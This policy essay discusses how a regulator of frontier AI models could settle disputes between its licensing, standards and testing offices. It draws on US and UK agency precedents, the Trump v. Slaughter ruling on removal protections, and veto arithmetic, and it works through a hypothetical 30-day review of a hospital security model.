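One way is to reserve a share of all income for those three jobs. If a regulator receives $20 million from taxes and $20 million from fees, a 40 per cent share gives them $16 million. If applications double and fees rise to $40 million, they get $24 million, so the regulator can hire more people to check whether the licences were a good idea as it hires more to grant them. The law would have to define the fees as covering the cost of the whole system, as the June draft does, or developers would argue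 that they were paying for work unrelated to their applications.

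## Who settles disputes between the offices?

The standards office may want to refuse a model that the licensing office wants to approve. A protected budget keeps an office working, but it doesn't settle such disputes. Legislatures have tried several rules for similar disputes in other fields, and the results suggest that a decision rule can't make up for an unclear standard, or for officials who all answer to the same person.

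### One head, a vote or a ranking of goals

A single head can settle disputes between offices quickly. In 2016 the FDA's reviewers thought that a trial with twelve boys was too little evidence to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, approved it anyway. One of her senior reviewers appealed to the FDA's commissioner, who deferred to her judgement. It was clear who was responsible for the decision, but it overruled the people who had studied the data most closely, and the commissioner preferred not to judge the science himself.

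A commission would settle disputes by vote, which makes it harder for one official to do a company a favour but also makes it more likely that the agency does nothing. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six members, no more than three of whom can belong to one party, and needs four votes to act. It often deadlocks on enforcement, and for most of the time between September 2019 and December 2020 it didn't have enough members to vote. In an AI regulator, a deadlock would keep a model off the market if developers needed approval to sell it, but would leave it on sale if the commission could only order withdrawals.

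A legislature can also rank the goals in advance, as Britain did when it made competition secondary to safety in banking. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a stricter ranking. It must set limits on common air pollutants to protect health, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that it may not consider the cost. Industry therefore can't overturn a limit by proving that it is expensive. But in 2011, when the EPA was about to tighten its limit on ozone, President Obama asked it to withdraw the plan, citing the burden on a weak economy. The agency didn't tighten the limit until 2015. The ranking restricted the reasons the EPA could give for its decision, but it did not stop the President from delaying it.

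### Giving another office a say

Putting all the offices in one agency does not remove the need for such rules. The law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) point out in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that the Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than forty agencies, yet disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued. They expect that merging the financial regulators would turn a problem between agencies into one within a single agency.

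They describe a scale of ways in which Congress gives one agency a say in another's decisions, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, though it may ask for advice | The EPA, when it registers a pesticide |
| Ask for advice | Any federal agency whose project might endanger a protected species |
| Ask, then publish the advice and a reply | The EPA, when it writes pesticide rules that affect farming or health |
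| Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), when it licenses a hydropower dam |
| Get the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department, which needs the EPA's approval for rules on coal-mining waste |

The lightest form of consultation adds little, because agencies can usually ask each other for advice already. The other forms can be stronger than they look. Agencies only have to consult the wildlife services about protected species, but an agency that ignores their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice works almost like a veto. FERC has to publish findings whenever it rejects a recommendation on a dam, and Freeman and Rossi think this gives the advisers considerable influence and makes the process more like a negotiation.

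An explicit veto may matter even when nobody uses it. The Army Corps of Engineers issues tens of thousands of permits a year to fill in wetlands, and the EPA can block any of them. It did so only 14 times in the first fifty years of the Clean Water Act. The possibility of a veto gives developers and the Corps good reason to change a project beforehand, but a veto used this rarely gives little protection against ordinary mistakes.

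A narrower form of control would suit an AI regulator. The EPA limits radioactive releases from nuclear waste sites, and the nuclear regulator, the NRC, may not license a site on terms inconsistent with those limits. An AI standards office could bind the licensing office in the same way. It would decide what counts as too dangerous, but it could not interfere in a licensing decision that met its standard.

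### Dissents and courts

An official who loses a dispute can still explain their objections publicly. In February 2012 the NRC voted four to one to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the licence did not require the company to make all the safety improvements prompted by the Fukushima accident before the reactors started. A month later the NRC ordered several such improvements at American reactors, including the new ones at Vogtle. It was already working on those orders, so his dissent probably had little to do with them, but it gave journalists and Congress a specific list of improvements to check.

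Publishing a dissent takes little effort and doesn't delay a decision. It works best for people who can annoy their superiors without much risk to their careers. A commissioner with a fixed term has less to fear than a tester who wants a promotion, so an AI statute should let the heads of testing and standards attach a signed objection to any approval, with dangerous details removed.

Courts can settle these disputes firmly, but they are slow. FERC fined a trader, Brian Hunter, $30 million for manipulating the natural gas market in 2006 by trading futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and had its own case against him, told the appeals court that FERC had no authority over those trades. The court agreed in 2013, seven years after the trades. Federal agencies can rarely sue each other, so a dispute like this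 usually has to wait until a company or a citizens' group brings a case. Courts are better at deciding which agency has a power than at deciding whether a model is dangerous.

### What can a memorandum do?

Separate agencies usually try to avoid such disputes by signing memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements on how they will work together. According to Freeman and Rossi, these are perhaps the most common tool of coordination in the American government, and many are shorter than ten pages. Under one from 1954, either the FDA or the FTC, but normally not both, will act against a company over its prescription drug advertising. In others, agencies agree to share data or review an application together.

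A memorandum can't give an agency a power that Congress has withheld. Courts generally won't enforce one, and an agency that regrets signing can stop cooperating. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed a memorandum the next year, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. The Obama administration negotiated a new version in 2009, which named a lead agency for each kind of project, set deadlines and created a single shared record. White House involvement probably helped too.

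Even an order from Congress may not produce an agreement on time. The law quoted in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §8308* gave the CFTC and FERC 180 days from July 2010 to agree on how to handle their overlapping powers. Mondaq's *CFTC and FERC Issue Long Awaited Memoranda of Understanding* reports that they signed in January 2014, nearly three years late. By then the Hunter ruling had settled part of the dispute.

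An AI regulator and the FTC could use a memorandum to set a deadline for competition advice, name the officials responsible and create a shared file on each developer. If Congress wanted the regulator to respond publicly to that advice, putting the duty in the statute would be safer.

### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has gone further than a memorandum by giving several regulators a small joint organisation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) began in 2020 and has four members: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom and the data protection regulator, now called the Information Commission. They share the costs equally, and the forum has about 20 full-time staff.

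Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, uses the consent banner on a news site to explain why the four regulators need to talk to each other. The banner is a matter for the data protection regulator, but it also concerns the competition authority if a dominant platform designs it to steer users' data away from rivals. Advertisements on the same page may involve the other two regulators.

Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), decisions by the members' chief executives should be unanimous and cannot compel any member to do anything, and a member can leave after giving notice. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee called for a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between the regulators. The government refused, arguing that such a board might confuse questions of independence and accountability. A minister repeated the refusal the following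 July, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022).

The government had a point, because if the board told Ofcom to tolerate a risk and people got hurt, it would be hard to say which of them was to blame. But the committee had identified a real gap. The legal scholar Abrusci, in *Written evidence (DRG0009)*, warned that the forum's members might have unequal power and that voluntary coordination might not last.

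It has lasted so far. In October 2026 the members published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to AI agents that act for consumers. In November they published a joint letter to ministers on what the four regulators expect of companies selling these agents (DRCF, 2026). This work is useful because a company can read one document instead of guessing how four regulators will interpret their rules, but the members already largely agreed on it.

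A harder case arose when Google planned to remove from its Chrome browser the third-party cookies that track people across websites. The plan was meant to improve privacy, but could have strengthened Google against rival advertising firms. The competition and data protection regulators worked together on the case, and in 2022 Google gave the competition authority binding commitments. Google later dropped the plan, so the two regulators never had to make a final choice between privacy and competition.

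In its present form, the forum would not settle disputes about frontier models. Only independent bodies with statutory powers to regulate digital services can be members, so AISI could at most be a partner on particular projects. If Parliament creates the separate regulator that the Commons committee wants, that regulator could join, but it and the other members still couldn't overrule each other.

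### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American plans for an independent AI commission used to assume that the President could not dismiss its members over a policy disagreement. FTC commissioners had this protection, because the law allowed their dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Early in 2025, the resignation of the FTC's former chair left it about to divide evenly between the parties. In March, President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of the legal grounds and told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

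On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf, and voters can then hold him responsible for what they do. The dissenters thought this upset more than a century of law and practice. The Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the President can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history, and on the same day it ruled for one of the Fed's governors. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling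 as a narrow one about her chance to argue her case.

A new AI regulator would lack the Federal Reserve's history, so if it wrote binding rules, judged violations or took companies to court, the President could almost certainly dismiss its leaders. A commission would still have some advantages over a department, such as Senate confirmation, several points of view and recorded votes. But its members could no longer count on keeping their jobs if they refused to approve a model the President wanted released. The ruling matters less for the bills that put the regulator in the Commerce Department, because nobody expected an assistant secretary to be safe from dismissal.

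It also weakens the idea of using a second agency as a check. The FTC can warn that a licensing decision will create a monopoly, but its chair now answers to the president, just as the Secretary of Commerce does.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. The effect would depend on the wording. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes and the President's party holds three seats. If the President dismisses the other two members, the commission can't act. But if the law requires four-fifths of the members *in office*, the remaining three can act on their own. Even the stricter wording helps only when inaction is safe, because a president who opposed stopping a dangerous model would welcome a commission that couldn't vote.

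Congress may find it easier to protect the testers from removal by the President than to protect the regulator. The Court left room for such protection at bodies that exercise no executive power, and it did not decide whether Congress can still protect some junior officers chosen by a department head. An institute that only measured models and published the results might therefore be able to keep a director whom the President disliked. This is uncertain because the Court declined to define executive power fully, but it is a new argument for separating testing from enforcement.

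Thomas would rely on the board of his self-regulatory organisation, whose members the President could not remove. But a president who controlled the organisation's government supervisor could still block a strict rule or overturn a penalty. The supervisor would have to approve the board's rules, and it could demand a new rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. A company that lost an enforcement case could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and only then to a federal court. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons for its own rules and allow courts to review disputes over them, which would at least make interference visible.

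British ministers can also influence regulators, although the American ruling does not apply in Britain. In January 2025 the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority left after ministers decided they wanted someone more focused on economic growth.

### How many vetoes?

Giving every office a veto reduces the risk that one office will approve a dangerous model by mistake or under pressure, but it can also block many sound models. Suppose that four offices review each model, and that each wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound models and misses 30 per cent of dangerous ones. If their errors are independent and a single objection blocks a release, only 0.8 per cent of dangerous models pass (0.3⁴), but 34 per cent of sound ones are blocked (1 − 0.9⁴).

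| Rule | Sound models that pass | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One office decides alone | 90% | 30% |
| Any one of four can block | 66% | 0.8% |
| Two of four must object | 95% | 8% |
| Three of four must object | 99.6% | 35% |

Requiring two objections is better than relying on one office in both respects, but the choice between one objection and two is harder. Suppose the offices review 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Letting any single office block a release would stop about 28 more sound models than requiring two objections, and would prevent an average of 0.38 more dangerous releases. That is about 73 sound models blocked for each additional dangerous one. Blocking that many is worthwhile if a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, but probably not if it would cause a wave of ordinary fraud.

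As with reviews in two countries, this depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If all four offices rely on the same test result, 30 per cent of dangerous models pass, however many vetoes there are. Partial dependence is nearly as harmful. Suppose a flaw in a shared test hides the danger in 20 per cent of dangerous models from all four offices. If each office independently misses one in eight of the rest, its overall error rate is still 30 per cent, but the share of dangerous models that gets past all four rises from 0.8 to 20 per cent.

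Four vetoes also help less when the offices look for different things. A competition economist will not notice that a model can attack a power station, so giving the economist a veto would block more safe models without stopping any more of the dangerous ones. Political pressure can also lead the offices to make the same mistake if one president can dismiss everyone who holds a veto.

Offices can share data without sharing all their methods. When the EPA and the road safety regulator wrote joint rules on vehicle emissions and fuel economy, they set up shared technical teams and examined each other's models of costs and benefits. Freeman and Rossi report that each agency improved its analysis but kept its own model. An AI regulator could similarly give its standards office all the raw test results and pay for a second test designed by a different team.

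### A 30-day review

The choice of rule could change a decision. In one hypothetical case, an American regulator has 30 days to review a model that finds and repairs security flaws for hospitals.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer applies for permission to release the model to the public |
| 10 | Testers report that the model broke into a copy of a hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts, using hacking tools that anyone can download |
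| 13 | The standards office notices that its rule bars models that can do this "unaided", but doesn't say whether common tools count as aid |
| 17 | The FTC advises that only one other company sells a comparable product, so a refusal would leave hospitals with a single supplier |
| 20 | The EU's AI Office asks for the test results, because the developer also plans to launch in Europe |
| 30 | The decision is due |

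If the regulator has a single head, everyone presents their case to that person on day 25. The head could approve the model for vetted hospitals and security firms only, which would keep a second supplier in the market and keep the model away from most criminals. The AI Office would get a summary that left out the method of attack. That would be a good result, but the head could also approve a full public release on the same evidence, perhaps after a call from the White House. Nobody outside the regulator would learn what the testers had found unless the law required publication.

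If the standards office had a veto, it would probably block the release. It could reasonably conclude that the model had passed the danger point, since criminals can download the tools too, and it would have no duty to consider the hospitals' choice of supplier. The developer would have to add safeguards and apply again, and hospitals would depend on one company in the meantime. The AI Office would learn of the refusal, but the international office would have to decide separately whether the AI Office could see the evidence.

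Now suppose the licensing office makes the decision but must consult the others and publish its reasons. On day 21 it circulates a draft approving a public release. The testers object in writing, so the licensing office has to explain why tools that anyone can download make the result less worrying. It would struggle to do so convincingly and would probably limit the release to vetted customers. It would also tell the FTC that this keeps a second supplier in the market. The AI Office could read the published reasons on day 30 and ask for the confidential part under whatever agreement the two governments had. The outcome is much the same as under a sensible head, but it depends less on having one. This arrangement takes more staff time, and the licensing office might still publish bland reasons and approve the release it wanted.

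Ranking safety above competition would not have helped much here, because the offices disagree about whether the model is too dangerous under the rule. Only the standards office can properly resolve that, by defining "unaided" for the next applicant.

The law would also have to specify what happens on day 31 if the offices still disagree. ARI would halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a developer's safeguard is in dispute. Halting is the safer default for a model that can break into hospital computer systems. But it would give any office that can prolong a dispute a veto that Congress did not grant, so a named official should have to decide within a fixed number of days.
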